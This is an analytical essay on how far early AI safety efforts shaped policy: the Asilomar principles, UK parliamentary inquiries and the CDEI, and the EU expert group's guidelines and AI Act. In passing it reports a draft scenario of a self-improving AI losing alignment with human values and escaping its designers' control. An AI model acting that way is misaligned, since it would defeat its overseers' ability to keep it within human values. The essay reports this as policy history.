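FLI held its next conference at Asilomar, California, where an invited group of AI researchers, entrepreneurs, economists, lawyers and philosophers agreed on 23 principles over two and a half days. By June 2023, 1,797 AI and robotics researchers and 3,923 other people had signed them, according to the California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023). Far fewer people signed the principles than signed either letter, but the signatories included research leaders at DeepMind, Google Brain, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI.

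Most of the Asilomar principles use "should", and only three use "must". One of the three is about personal data. Under the other two, catastrophic or existential risks "must be subject to planning and mitigation efforts", and AI systems that improve or copy themselves "must be subject to strict safety and control measures". This is fairly strong language for a text that executives of AI companies endorsed. But the principles do not specify who should impose the measures, or what should happen to a developer who ignores them.

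### California's endorsement

California's legislature endorsed the principles within two years. Kevin Kiley, a member of the State Assembly, introduced the resolution in April 2018, and both houses had passed it by 30 August, according to Open States' *ACR 215* (2018), an entry on a website that tracks state legislatures. Nobody voted against it. Kiley told Techwire that advances in AI would "shake the foundations of just about every policy area". He recommended the principles by listing the people behind them: Musk, Stephen Hawking, and the heads of AI at Facebook, Google and Apple. This is the best evidence that the signatures impressed a politician, although he may have chosen those names because he thought they would impress a reporter.

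The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) is a concurrent resolution, which is a statement of opinion. It expressed support for the principles as "guiding values" for the development of AI and for public policy, but created no duty for AI developers and spent no money. The Future of Life Institute called the vote "historic" in *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018), while conceding that the principles "do not establish enforceable policies or regulations".

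In June 2023 Assembly Member Hoover introduced an almost identical resolution. Its only instruction was for the Assembly's chief clerk to send him copies. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2023), a staff analysis of the resolution, said that using the principles "could help to protect Californians". It listed four other AI bills from that year and linked none of them to the principles. If any Californian law had drawn on the principles in the five years since the first endorsement, the analysis would have been an obvious place to mention it. Nobody, including FLI, had registered support for the new resolution.

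The Assembly adopted the resolution by 74 votes to none. The last step listed in Open States' *ACR 96* (2023) is its referral to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 23 August. On the same day, the legislature finished passing a resolution that supported a rival set of principles. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence* (2023) committed legislators to examining and implementing the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights. Party politics may explain the different outcomes better than the merits of the two texts, because the successful resolution also endorsed President Biden's vision for AI and 61 of its 65 sponsors were Democrats.

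The principles appeared again in June 2025, in a staff analysis of a bill that would stop a company from defending itself in court by arguing that its AI had caused the harm autonomously. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316* (2025) describes the principles and the 2018 endorsement as background. It also quotes a "key admonition" to recognise that the risks of AI are "potentially catastrophic or existential", although none of the 23 principles has that wording. It does not quote Principle 9, on the responsibility of designers and builders, which is much closer to the subject of the bill. Staff would probably have noticed Principle 9 if the bill had come from the principles. This is a citation from after 2023, and it would still be only a citation if the bill became law.

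California's endorsement puts the principles at level 2. This is an imperfect fit because a legislature is not an advisory body, but the resolution had no more legal force than advice. After 2023 the only trace of the principles is citations, which are level 1. The resolution clearly depended on the principles, since it consisted mostly of their text. There is no similar evidence for any binding rule, and the case that later regulation would have been different without the principles is weak.

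### The OECD principles and the "dozen sets" that followed

The Asilomar principles might have had more influence through other texts. In May 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles that Rotenberg calls the first endorsed by national governments. If the OECD's drafters took their ideas from Asilomar, the two texts should resemble each other most where the Asilomar principles were unusual.

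| Subject | Asilomar principles, 2017 | OECD principles, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Systems "safe and secure throughout their operational lifetime" | Systems robust, secure and safe throughout their life cycle |
| Explanation | A way to find out why a system caused harm | Enough information for people to challenge a harmful result |
| Values | Dignity, rights, freedoms and cultural diversity | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values |
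| Responsibility | Designers and builders as "stakeholders in the moral implications" | Accountability of those who develop or operate systems for their proper functioning |
| Benefits | Prosperity shared by all of humanity | Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being |
| Catastrophic or existential risk | Planning and mitigation in proportion to expected impact | No specific principle |
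| Self-improving systems | Strict safety and control measures | No specific principle |

The Asilomar and OECD principles are most alike on safety, which both apply to the whole working life of a system. The OECD may have borrowed this, but engineers thought about safety this way long before 2017, so the resemblance would be quite likely without any contact. The texts also overlap on rights, explanation and shared benefits, which people in AI ethics were promoting at the same time. The OECD left out the part of the Asilomar principles that most clearly came from the safety groups. Its drafters may have read the principles, but the comparison gives little reason to think that the safety groups' main concern reached the OECD through them.

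Belfield's claim is broader. He wrote that "over a dozen sets of principles from a range of groups followed" Asilomar. That is accurate, but the order of events doesn't show that Asilomar influenced the other groups. In his own chronology, Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after some 3,000 of its employees had signed a letter against Project Maven, its contract with the US Department of Defense. The protest explains the timing of Google's principles much more directly than Asilomar does. Interest in shared norms was also growing before Asilomar, as technology companies had set up the Partnership on AI to develop good practice four months before the conference.

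Blue and Hogan (2024) offer Belfield some support. In *Getting democracy wrong*, they attack the Asilomar principles but accept that they "played an agenda-setting role" for later frameworks. This is weaker evidence than a critic's concession usually is, because Blue and Hogan had a reason to make the principles look important: their criticism matters more if the principles were influential. They also rely on a survey of AI principles, and similarities in a survey can't show who influenced whom.

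Rotenberg traces a different history, from the OECD principles and the Universal Guidelines for AI, which a coalition of privacy and consumer groups published in 2018, to the EU AI Act. He doesn't mention Asilomar. In his view, each new framework builds on earlier ones, and most elements of good AI governance, such as impact assessments and supervisory authorities, were well known before generative AI arrived in 2022.

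His account has the same faults as Belfield's. He helped to draft several of the frameworks he describes, so he is also an insider, though of a different movement, and he relies mostly on the order of events. But his history shows that there was another route to government policy. The Universal Guidelines include a duty to shut down an AI system that people can no longer control. Loss of control was one of the safety groups' central worries, and privacy campaigners were proposing a firmer rule on it than anything in the Asilomar principles. They could have taken the worry from the safety groups or reached it through their own ideas about accountability. Either way, a later rule on human control need not have come from Asilomar.

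### The criticism of the Asilomar model

FLI chose Asilomar in reference to an earlier success. In 1974 biologists had called for a voluntary halt to some research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. About 140 scientists met at Asilomar in February 1975 to decide how to resume it safely. They assigned risk levels to different experiments and matched precautions to those levels. Their recommendations helped form the basis of guidelines that the US National Institutes of Health issued 17 months later, in July 1976, for the research it funded. That result would be level 3 on the scale used for the AI efforts.

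The biologists had several advantages over the AI researchers of 2017. They were discussing particular experiments, most of them worked in public institutions, and a government agency could attach conditions to their grants. The AI researchers agreed on values, many of them worked for private companies, and no agency could cut off their money. Quartz's *The Asilomar genetics conference offers hints for AI ethics* noted in 2023 that the AI conference "only has principles", and that the field still needed to agree on which kinds of research were hazardous and how to limit them.

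Blue and Hogan object to the model even when it works. They argue that at both conferences the people developing a technology decided which risks deserved discussion, and everyone else could only react. Paul Berg, the biochemist who organised the 1975 meeting, counted avoiding strict government regulation among its successes. He also warned in 2008 that this kind of self-governance would come too late once scientists from corporations dominated a field. Blue and Hogan think AI had reached that point by 2017. They point out that that year's conference was invitation-only, that leading critics of the AI industry such as Timnit Gebru and Joy Buolamwini were absent, and that the public had no say in the agenda. They also find the principles vague. Principle 12, for example, gives people rights over data they generate but leaves out data that others collect about them.

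Blue and Hogan have good evidence about who attended. They have less evidence that the principles strengthened industry's control over regulation. If the principles did so, their influence was negative, because they delayed binding rules. But Blue and Hogan do not identify a rule that anyone dropped or delayed because of the principles. In California, at least, the 2018 endorsement did not stop legislators from passing a binding bill, SB 1047, in 2024, though the governor vetoed it.

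A defender of the principles could reply that they were meant to build consensus, so it is unfair to judge them as failed regulation. FLI's AI policy lead, Jessica Cussins, said in 2018 that California's support would help to establish "a framework of shared values" between policy-makers, researchers and others. California Senate staff described the principles as "aspirational rather than prescriptive". This is a reasonable answer to the complaint that nobody could enforce the principles, but not to Blue and Hogan's complaint about who took part, because they object to a consensus among invited experts.

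The consensus was also less useful than FLI had hoped. FLI's open letter of March 2023, which called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful AI systems, cited the Asilomar principles and quoted the one on managing advanced AI "with commensurate care and resources". Because FLI was citing its own work, the citation is not evidence that the principles influenced anyone else. But FLI also complained in the letter that the main AI laboratories were not doing this planning and management, six years after their leaders had endorsed the principles. It said so publicly even though it had every reason to present the principles as a success.

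## What came of the evidence given to the British Parliament?

A British parliamentary committee publishes a report on the evidence it has taken, and the government publishes a reply, whereas nobody has to answer an open letter. Claims of influence on the report or the reply are therefore fairly easy to check. Two universities each claimed credit for the recommendation in the House of Commons Science and Technology Committee's *Robotics and artificial intelligence* (2016) that Britain should have a standing Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

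### Two claims to one recommendation

The committee wanted to base the Commission at the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. The Commission would establish principles for AI and advise the government on "any regulation required on limits to its progression". The University of Oxford wrote that Owen Cotton-Barratt's testimony had informed this recommendation. The University of Cambridge credited Huw Price in *Artificial Intelligence governance, ethics, and foresight*, a case study about CFI, and claimed that the committee had agreed with his suggestion. Both universities cited paragraphs 65 and 73 of the report.

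The committee makes its recommendation in paragraph 73 without naming anyone. In paragraph 65 it quotes Cotton-Barratt, but only for his view that Britain was leading the world in research on these questions. It attributes the idea of a commission to the joint written evidence from FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project, and does not mention Price there. Price's submission is cited in a footnote to the introduction, as one of two sources for the statement that nobody had yet built a general artificial intelligence.

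Each university therefore overstated what its own witness had done. Both claims have some basis, because Cotton-Barratt's institute and the centre Price co-founded both put their names to the joint evidence, and either man may have helped write it. An accurate claim would have credited the joint evidence and acknowledged the other organisations behind it.

The House of Commons Science and Technology Committee cited Cotton-Barratt in at least six paragraphs of its report, which drew on 67 written submissions and 12 witnesses. But his main advice to legislators, that rules for present systems should still work for far more powerful ones, does not appear among the committee's conclusions on governance. One of the six paragraphs quotes him on AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go. He said that nobody really knew how the program was better than the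 best human player. The committee's transcript shows that he was repeating a point made by an earlier witness, Stephen Muggleton, and said so, which means that a count of citations would wrongly credit the point to Cotton-Barratt.

### Who else wanted a commission

The joint evidence called for a "Warnock-Style" Commission. Mary Warnock had chaired an inquiry into the ethics of in vitro fertilisation in the early 1980s, and a regulator of fertility treatment followed. Several other people suggested something similar to the committee.

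| Source | Proposal |
|---|---|
| Nesta, an innovation charity (February 2016) | A Machine Intelligence Commission with powers like those of the former Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution |
| Price | A standing body on the long-term future of AI, under the Government Chief Scientific Adviser |
| FHI, CSER, FLI and the Global Priorities Project | A "Warnock-Style" Commission |
| Future Advocacy, a think tank | The same |
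| Philip Nelson of Research Councils UK | Probably, in time, something like the Civil Aviation Authority |
| The committee's recommendation | A standing Commission at the Alan Turing Institute |

Nesta had published its proposal a month before the committee opened its inquiry. The committee also quoted Nesta's chief executive, who had complained that "it's currently no-one's job to work out what needs to be done". At the hearing in May, before Cotton-Barratt spoke, Nick Jennings of the Royal Society's working group on machine learning called the Warnock inquiry a good model. The committee had already received the joint evidence by then, so his remark doesn't show who thought of the comparison first, but it does suggest that the comparison was an easy one for British scientists to make.

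The committee's choice differs from the joint proposal in that Warnock's inquiry reported and disbanded, whereas the committee wanted a standing body. Price had also asked for a standing body, and Nesta's model, the Royal Commission on Environmental Pollution, had been one. This gives the Cambridge claim a little support that paragraph 65 does not. But the committee had a closer precedent in its own earlier report on big data, which had recommended a Council of Data Ethics. The government had agreed and was setting one up, also at the Alan Turing Institute, and the committee asked for the new Commission to work closely with it. MPs who had just secured one standing body on data could easily have thought of a second for AI.

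The joint evidence reaches level 2, because an advisory body cited its proposal and then recommended something very similar. Price's own submission is at level 1. The case that either made a difference is weak, because Nesta and Future Advocacy were making much the same request.

Only part of the report concerned safety as the groups meant it. The committee listed safety last among six issues, after transparency, bias and privacy, and left catastrophic risk out of the Commission's remit. In discussing how to verify that systems behave as intended, it mentioned press reports that DeepMind and Oxford academics were developing a "kill switch", a way to interrupt a system without the system learning to prevent it. The Oxford academic was Stuart Armstrong of FHI. Oxford listed the paper on this work in its case study but did not claim the committee's mention of it, although that mention is a clearer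 sign of safety research's influence than the Commission is.

### The Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation

The government replied on 16 January 2017, according to the UK Parliament's *Robotics and artificial intelligence inquiry*. Three days later the British Academy (2017) published a comment from the two chairs of its joint data governance project with the Royal Society. They welcomed the government's "signal" that it would draw on expertise to find the best principles and regulation. That sounds weaker than a promise to create a Commission. The Commission never opened, and in November 2017 ministers instead announced the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), an advisory body within the government's digital department.

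The University of Cambridge obtained a statement about CFI's part in this from an official who worked on it, so the evidence is stronger than for either university's part in the Commons recommendation. Cora Govett, a deputy director at the department, wrote that Stephen Cave, CFI's executive director, had given her team "critical help" while it was establishing the need for a new body, and had "heavily shaped CDEI's early programme of work". She mentioned round tables and a discussion paper on targeting, the use of personal data to decide what each person sees online.

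This is a friendly testimonial, but it is more useful than most because it is specific and can be partly checked. One of the Centre's first two reviews was indeed about online targeting. Cambridge claimed that the government would have left AI out of the Centre's remit without CFI, but Govett did not say that.

Cambridge describes CFI's role in three different ways in its case study. In the summary, it claims that CFI's research "has led to" the inclusion of AI governance in the remit. Two pages later it calls CFI "partly responsible" for this, and then "one of many organisations lobbying for this new form of governance". The last description is the most believable, since it weakens the university's case. The Royal Society and the British Academy had called for a new body to oversee data governance in June 2017, and the Conservative Party had promised a commission on data use and ethics in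 its manifesto for that month's election, so some such body would probably have appeared without CFI. The new body's name also suggests that it owed at least as much to the debate about data as to the one about AI.

CFI's advice to the department reaches level 3, because the government paid for the new Centre and the responsible official described CFI's influence on its design. The evidence that CFI affected the Centre's creation is weak, and the evidence that it affected the early programme is moderate. These ratings apply to private discussions with civil servants, not to evidence given to Parliament. CFI also argued for a new body in its evidence to the House of Lords in autumn 2017, but that was only weeks before the Centre was announced.

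The Centre's other early review was about bias in algorithms. Its work came closest to safety in 2021, when it published a plan for AI assurance, ways to check that a system does what its makers claim. In 2023 ministers created the AI Safety Institute as a separate organisation, although they already had an advisory body on AI. They renamed the Centre the Responsible Technology Adoption Unit in February 2024. The Centre never had the explicitly long-term remit that Price had wanted, and its first reviews dealt with immediate questions, as he had feared.

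### The Lords report of 2018

The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence reported on 16 April 2018, and the government replied on 28 June, according to the UK Parliament's *Government responds to report by Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence* (2018). The University of Oxford described two of the Lords' recommendations as following Nick Bostrom's testimony of 10 October 2017 and written evidence from FHI. That wording establishes only the order of events, and Oxford did not state that Bostrom or FHI had asked for either measure.

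One recommendation was that funding for PhD places in AI and machine learning "be further expanded". The word "further" shows that an expansion was already under way. By 2016 the research councils were funding four doctoral centres in robotics and related fields, and in the same month as Bostrom's testimony, Wendy Hall and Jérôme Pesenti called for more AI doctorates in an independent review for the government. It is also hard to see why this counts as safety policy, because most people who take a doctorate in machine learning go on to make AI systems more capable. Extra places reduce the risk only if enough of the students work on safety.

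The other recommendation is much closer to the groups' concerns. The Lords wanted universities and research councils to insist that applicants for AI grants show awareness of how their research "might be misused". If funders had enforced this, researchers would have had to think about misuse before starting work. This idea had a precedent too, since Nelson had told the Commons in 2016 that the research councils already gave researchers guidelines on the social and economic effects of their work. The Lords' version was stricter because it would have made awareness a condition of funding and it named misuse specifically.

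Oxford cites the paragraph or two of discussion before each recommendation, presumably because the Lords refer to FHI's evidence there. That is enough for level 1. Either recommendation would reach level 2 if FHI had proposed the measure itself. The case that FHI's evidence made a difference is weak for both the doctorates and the grant applications, though less obviously so for the grant applications.

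In its separate case study on existential risk, the University of Cambridge claimed one footnote in the Lords report, which cites the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI. It is footnote 9, so it is almost certainly in the introduction, while the recommendation on misuse is at paragraph 329. The footnote is therefore little evidence of where that recommendation came from.

Oxford also claimed to have influenced the All-Party Parliamentary Group on AI. The group quoted Allan Dafoe as saying that AI was both a national and an international issue, then recommended looking at it through "both a national and international lens". The similar wording shows where the advice came from, but the advice was uncontroversial. The group's meeting took place on 30 October 2017, ten months before Oxford began to employ Dafoe, according to its own staff table. The university was therefore claiming credit for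 a remark he made before it hired him, although he may already have had an informal connection with FHI.

### The group for future generations

A coordinator of the All-Party Parliamentary Group for Future Generations told the University of Cambridge that the group "would not exist" without CSER's research. This is the boldest counterfactual claim in these case studies.

The coordinator was hardly a neutral witness, because CSER had run the group's secretariat in its first year and Sam Hilton, one of the coordinators, was also a CSER research affiliate. But other evidence supports the claim. Natalie Jones, a Cambridge PhD student attached to CSER, had recommended such a group in an article with two co-authors, and CSER researchers then set it up with MPs and peers from several parties. Because they carried out their own proposal, there is little doubt that it led to the group.

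The article appeared in 2018, but the group's own account of its meetings on AI begins in July 2017, so the published article cannot have prompted the earliest meetings. Maas and colleagues also cite a 2017 text by Jones in this connection, and she and her colleagues had probably been discussing the proposal before the journal published it.

The group later worked with Lord Bird, founder of the *Big Issue* magazine, on a campaign for a Future Generations Bill, and CSER researchers advised on the draft. According to Cambridge, Bird confirmed that neither the campaign nor the bill would have existed without CSER. His statement is stronger evidence than the coordinator's because, as a peer with his own public reputation, he had less reason to credit CSER. But he became the group's co-chair in February 2019 and was in Cambridge to discuss the bill's launch by 1 March, so he may already have had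 a similar bill in mind. He could have modelled it on Wales's 2015 act on the well-being of future generations without CSER's help.

Bird introduced the bill in the Lords more than once, but Parliament had not passed it by the general election of July 2024. All-party groups lapse at each election unless members register them again. The current parliamentary register shows whether this one still exists.

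*Written evidence (RSK0063)*, by Avin, Sundaram and colleagues, lists the group among the "concrete policies" that CSER had proposed. That description is generous, since the group had no official powers. The group held five events in Parliament on managing technological risks, with CSER researchers among the speakers, and opened an inquiry into long-term thinking in policy-making. AI was one of its subjects, along with dangers such as engineered pandemics.

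The case that the group would not have existed without this early work is strong, and the same case for the bill is moderate. The trace reaches only level 1, because CSER helped to create the group that took up its recommendation, and no official body had adopted the recommendation. This is the clearest British example of an early effort that certainly made a difference, but the difference was to a group with no power over AI.

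### The 2021 strategy and "non-aligned" AI

In its National AI Strategy, published on 22 September 2021, the government committed to taking seriously "the long term risk of non-aligned Artificial General Intelligence". Maas and colleagues quoted this passage five days later. The government also told a unit called the Office for AI to coordinate work across departments to assess the long-term risks. Five years earlier, the Commons committee had opened its inquiry because the government could not produce a short statement of the evidence behind its AI policy.

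The passage is important because it came fourteen months before the release of ChatGPT, so ChatGPT cannot have prompted it. Some officials were already taking the safety groups' central worry seriously when most politicians had never used a language model.

The wording also suggests where the concern came from. "Non-aligned" is a term from AI safety research for a system whose goals differ from those that people want it to have. A civil servant who was worried about powerful AI in general would be unlikely to choose it. Somebody who drafted or commented on the strategy had probably read the research, or talked to people who had. Those people could include staff at DeepMind, a London company whose researchers used the same term. The phrase is good evidence that the field as a whole influenced the strategy, but not that any particular submission, meeting or book did.

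In their submission to the Cabinet Office, Maas and colleagues congratulated the government on the passage and remarked that government monitoring of AI had been a theme of CSER's work for years, but they did not claim credit for the passage. Doing so would have been awkward in a submission to the government, so their restraint is not evidence that CSER had no part in it.

Recent lobbying is at least as likely an explanation as anything from before 2020. Three months before the strategy appeared, Ord, Mercer and Dannreuther (2021), in *Future Proof*, urged the government to include extreme risks in its "upcoming AI strategy". They warned that these risks included a human-level AI whose objectives did not match human values, and they rated the government's attention to AI as limited. Toby Ord, a philosopher at FHI, had advised the Prime Minister's Office and the Cabinet Office. His co-authors,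 who ran the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, were a former ministerial policy adviser and a former Cabinet Office strategy consultant. The Prime Minister, Boris Johnson, quoted Ord in a speech to the United Nations on the day the government published the strategy. The strategy's drafters could have learned about long-term risks from AI without consulting the 2016 hearing.

Ord and colleagues also made costed proposals, such as £35 million a year for free computing power for uses including AI safety research, and £600,000 a year to track AI progress. If the government had later funded a similar programme, that would be better evidence of influence than a shared worry, because far fewer people would arrive at the same programme than would share the worry.

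This passage is not enough evidence to rate any single effort from before 2020 above level 0. The counterfactual case is weak for each effort but moderate for the field as a whole, from *Superintelligence* in 2014 to the lobbying of 2021. Without the field's work, the government might well have written something about long-term risk, but probably later and in different words.

The passage makes a connection with 2023 more plausible, because it made a government unit responsible for the subject before the public became interested. Documenting the connection would require an Office for AI assessment that officials used to plan the Bletchley summit, or testimony from someone who worked on both. Without such evidence, it remains possible that the 2021 commitment had little practical effect and that ministers started again with new advisers after ChatGPT.

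## What did seats on international expert groups achieve?

Members of an expert group help write its report, while witnesses to a parliamentary committee give evidence for a report that other people write. Jaan Tallinn of CSER and FLI sat on the HLEG, the European Commission's expert group on AI. From June 2018 its 52 members had to draft ethics guidelines for AI, and then recommendations on policy and investment. Tallinn was therefore much closer to the people who later wrote the EU's AI Act than any witness in London was to the British government.

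Tallinn was one of 52 members. In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta counted 23 members from companies such as Nokia, Google and IBM, and only four experts in ethics. Including lobbying associations brought the industry total to 26, half the group. The Commission's list gave Tallinn's affiliation as his investment firm, Ambient Sound Investments, so he did not formally represent CSER. When the guidelines came out, CSER announced that Tallinn had been a member and that two of its researchers, Shahar Avin and Haydn Belfield, had contributed advice, but it did not credit any of the three with a particular passage.

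### The draft, the advice and the final text

AI HLEG published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) on 18 December and took comments until 1 February 2019. It received more than 500, according to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), and presented the final version on 8 April. The advice from Cambridge is also public, so anyone can compare the two versions and check whether Avin and Belfield had asked for the changes.

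Avin and Belfield's clearest request was about robustness and safety, which they wrote "work best as stand-alone requirements". These were the eighth and ninth of the draft's ten requirements for trustworthy AI, which were listed alphabetically. A robust system copes with errors and attacks, while a safe one does what it is supposed to do without harming users, resources or the environment. They compared an AI system to a bridge, which nobody would trust unless it was both reliable and safe.

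The group already listed robustness and safety as separate requirements, and Avin and Belfield seem to have asked it to keep them separate. Instead, it cut its ten requirements to seven, mostly by merging them in pairs, and the second of the seven is "technical robustness and safety". One could argue that Avin and Belfield only wanted to keep the two apart from subjects such as privacy, in which case they got what they asked for. But they also stressed that each has its own extensive field of study, which is a reason to keep them apart from each other, so the more natural reading is that the group turned their request down. It probably wasn't rejecting their argument in particular, since it merged six other requirements in the same way.

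Their other suggestions were more successful. CSER's *Response to the HLEG* listed many methods, mostly from the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Avin and Belfield had helped to write.

| Subject | Draft, December 2018 | Cambridge advice | Guidelines, April 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness and safety | Two requirements out of ten | Both as stand-alone requirements | One joint requirement out of seven |
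| Staged attacks to find weaknesses | "Adversarial test and bounty hunting" | Red teaming, and confidential reporting of vulnerabilities | "Red teams", and bounties for outsiders who report weaknesses responsibly |
| Whistleblowers | Absent from the requirement on accountability | Protection, as a possible way to prevent misuse | Protection for whistleblowers, NGOs and trade unions |
| Malicious use | Mainly hacking | Measures from the 2018 report | Abuse by malicious actors, with a footnote to the 2018 report |
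| Hardware | No security measure | Security features in chips, and monitoring of hardware | No such measure |
| Long-term risks | A controversial subsection | No comment | A short paragraph with a footnote |

A red team consists of experts who attack a system to find its faults. The draft already had this idea, so the expert group mainly adopted the name. The change about whistleblowers could easily have come from somebody else, because a trade union or consumer organisation is more likely than a research centre to ask for protection for trade unions and NGOs.

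The footnote is much better evidence. The experts referred readers of their passage on security to the malicious-use report for possible measures, and listed Avin first among its authors, although the lead author was Miles Brundage of FHI. They cited section 2.7 of the EU's Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence in the footnote before it, the same section Avin and Belfield had quoted to them. Each of these details could be a coincidence, but together they make it likely that someone was working from the Cambridge advice.

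That person could have been Tallinn, and he might have proposed the same footnote even if Avin and Belfield had never written their submission, so the seat and the submission have to share a rating. The rating is level 2, because an advisory body adopted a small part of the advice and there is a moderately strong case that the guidelines would otherwise have been worded slightly differently. The guidelines left out the suggestions that would have been hardest to find elsewhere, such as monitoring AI hardware and assessing the risks of research before publishing it.

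### The section on long-term risks

The most direct statement of the safety groups' concerns was in section 5.5 of the draft, on "potential longer-term concerns". The experts reasoned that some scenarios might be very unlikely but so harmful that a careful risk assessment should still include them. They gave three examples. Artificial consciousness could create large amounts of suffering. Artificial moral agents, systems that make their own judgments about right and wrong and act on them, could make it unclear who was responsible for their actions. An AI that repeatedly built more powerful successors might lose its alignment with human values, even if its designers had carefully built in those values. The experts proposed spending money on reducing the uncertainty about such risks.

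The group warned above the section that it had been "highly controversial" among members, and asked the public for views on it. Avin and Belfield didn't respond to that request, although their centre exists to study such risks. They did advise against "robot apocalypse" stories and suggested describing AI as a dual-use technology instead. Perhaps they thought Tallinn could make the case from inside the group, or that practical security advice was more likely to succeed.

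Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher at the University of Mainz and a member of the group, was the section's best-known defender. He conceded to Klöver and Fanta that the scenarios were very unlikely, but thought the group should not ignore them. Klöver and Fanta reported that two other members, the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum and the philosopher Luciano Floridi, had threatened to withdraw if the concerns stayed in. They also reported that the final version reduced the section to a footnote, in which the group noted that some members took such risks seriously and many others thought them unrealistic.

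This slightly exaggerates the deletion. The final guidelines still have a short paragraph on longer-term concerns, in which the group recommended assessing them regularly because of their possible impact. The footnote belongs to that paragraph. The group removed the proposal to spend money and the explanations, including the one about a self-improving system that escapes its designers' values.

Klöver and Fanta did not print a reply from Dignum or Floridi, so only one side's account of the alleged threat is available. Floridi had argued in the magazine *Aeon* in 2016 that truly intelligent machines were logically possible but utterly implausible. Someone who believes that has a good reason to keep such machines out of guidelines for companies building medical software and credit scores. Mentioning conscious machines might also have led readers to take the pages on discrimination less seriously.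 AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies automated decisions, has since made a more moderate version of the argument. It takes long-term risks seriously but thinks the outsized attention to superintelligence makes AI harder to govern.

The argument for keeping the section was that it required only a page and some research money, which was reasonable if there was even a small chance that the scenarios mattered. The group had labelled them as speculative and had not asked any company to act on them. Floridi thought the scenarios too unlikely to be worth discussing, while Metzinger thought nobody knew enough to say so. They disagreed about whether one can give a sensible probability to something that has never happened.

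Metzinger also complained that industry members had pushed to remove the term "red lines", meaning uses of AI that Europe should never allow. He and Urs Bergmann of the retailer Zalando had the job of drafting these, which included autonomous weapons, scoring citizens, identifying people by their faces, and systems that pose as human. Metzinger called the whole exercise "ethics washing", a debate about ethics that companies encourage to delay laws. Ursula Pachl of the European consumer organisation BEUC, another member, named Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl of the lobby group Digitaleurope as a leading opponent of the term. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

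A leaked draft supports part of this account. Freshfields' *EU presents draft AI ethical guidelines* mentions that the earlier draft had a list of "Red Lines", which the group had replaced with "critical concerns" by the time it published the December version. This confirms that the red lines existed, but not who removed them. The dispute over the long-term section was separate. Klöver and Fanta named academic ethicists as the people who objected to that section, so industry lobbying does not explain why it shrank.

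In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who writes about existential risk, reports that he worked with Metzinger on text for the guidelines and that none of it survived. Both men were disappointed with the result. In an opinion piece excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, Metzinger called the guidelines a compromise he was not proud of and complained that they ignored long-term risks, though he thought they were the best in the world on the subject.

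The section probably originated with the Effective Altruism Foundation, a group in the German-speaking world that was especially concerned with suffering, rather than in Cambridge. Metzinger helped write a policy paper for the foundation in 2015. He refers to it in his own proposals for regulating AI, *Towards a Global Artificial Intelligence Charter*, which the European Parliament published in 2018. This origin would explain why artificial consciousness, which was never a priority for CSER, came first in the draft's list of examples. The early work behind the section reached level 2 in a very diluted form. The case that it made a difference is moderate, because few other members seem likely to have written such a section without Metzinger.

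### Cambridge's claim about the White Paper

In February 2020 the Commission published a White Paper setting out options for regulating AI, ahead of any legislation. The University of Cambridge claimed that CSER had "a significant influence" on it through two written submissions and extensive discussions with the HLEG. As evidence, the university provided a copy of the advice CSER submitted.

That shows the advice existed. Elsewhere in the case study, Cambridge supported its claims with testimonials, including Lord Bird's, but it offered none from a Commission official or a member of the expert group, and that absence counts against the claim. Cambridge also didn't date the two submissions. Belfield and several colleagues answered the Commission's public consultation on the White Paper in 2020, and if that was the second submission, it came too late to affect the text.

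Members of the HLEG doubted that they had much influence on the White Paper. Two months after it appeared, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, a philosopher at the University of Vienna, wrote in *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics* (Tagesspiegel Background) that the Commission had developed it without direct input from the group. Officials had not waited for the group's final results, and the members learned about the White Paper from the press. Metzinger and Coeckelbergh complained that the Commission had mostly ignored their detailed proposals, such as a plan for 720 professorships in AI ethics, one for every major European university.

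This was testimony against their own interest, but they were angry and overstated their case. The White Paper listed the group's seven requirements, and Metzinger and Coeckelbergh themselves welcomed that it kept the ideal of trustworthiness and proposed checking AI systems before they are sold. The most likely explanation is that officials used the guidelines of April 2019 and had little time for what came afterwards. Ursula von der Leyen had promised AI legislation within her first 100 days as Commission president, and the White Paper was what the Commission could finish by then.

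Cambridge could therefore have influenced the White Paper only through its discussions with the expert group and the guidelines the group produced. The Commission mainly took the list of seven requirements from those guidelines, and that list combines robustness and safety in a single item, contrary to Cambridge's advice. The submissions are at level 0 as an influence on the White Paper, and the case that it would have been different without them is weak.

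### What the guidelines contributed to the AI Act

The HLEG as a whole was much more successful than its disappointed members expected. When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it wrote in the explanatory memorandum that it had derived the minimum requirements for high-risk systems from the group's guidelines, which more than 350 organisations had tested. This is nearly conclusive evidence of influence, since the drafters named their source. AI4Media's *Ethics and Trustworthy AI Initiatives* also describes the guidelines as paving the way for the AI regulation, but that phrase is too vague to add much.

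Recital 27 of the final Act also refers to the guidelines and lists their seven requirements as non-binding principles, again with robustness and safety together. Recitals explain a law's purpose but create no duties. The European Parliament had wanted to put similar principles in an article of the Act, but negotiators moved them to the recital.

Some of the red lines even reappeared later. In June 2019 the HLEG's second report, whose drafting Pachl and Bonefeld-Dahl had led, recommended banning the mass scoring of individuals. The Act bans social scoring and, with exceptions, the police's use of live facial recognition in public places. It also requires companies to tell people when they are dealing with a machine. Only autonomous weapons were left out, because the Act does not cover military uses. Metzinger's fear that the ethics debate would replace binding rules proved wrong, though the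 debate may have delayed them.

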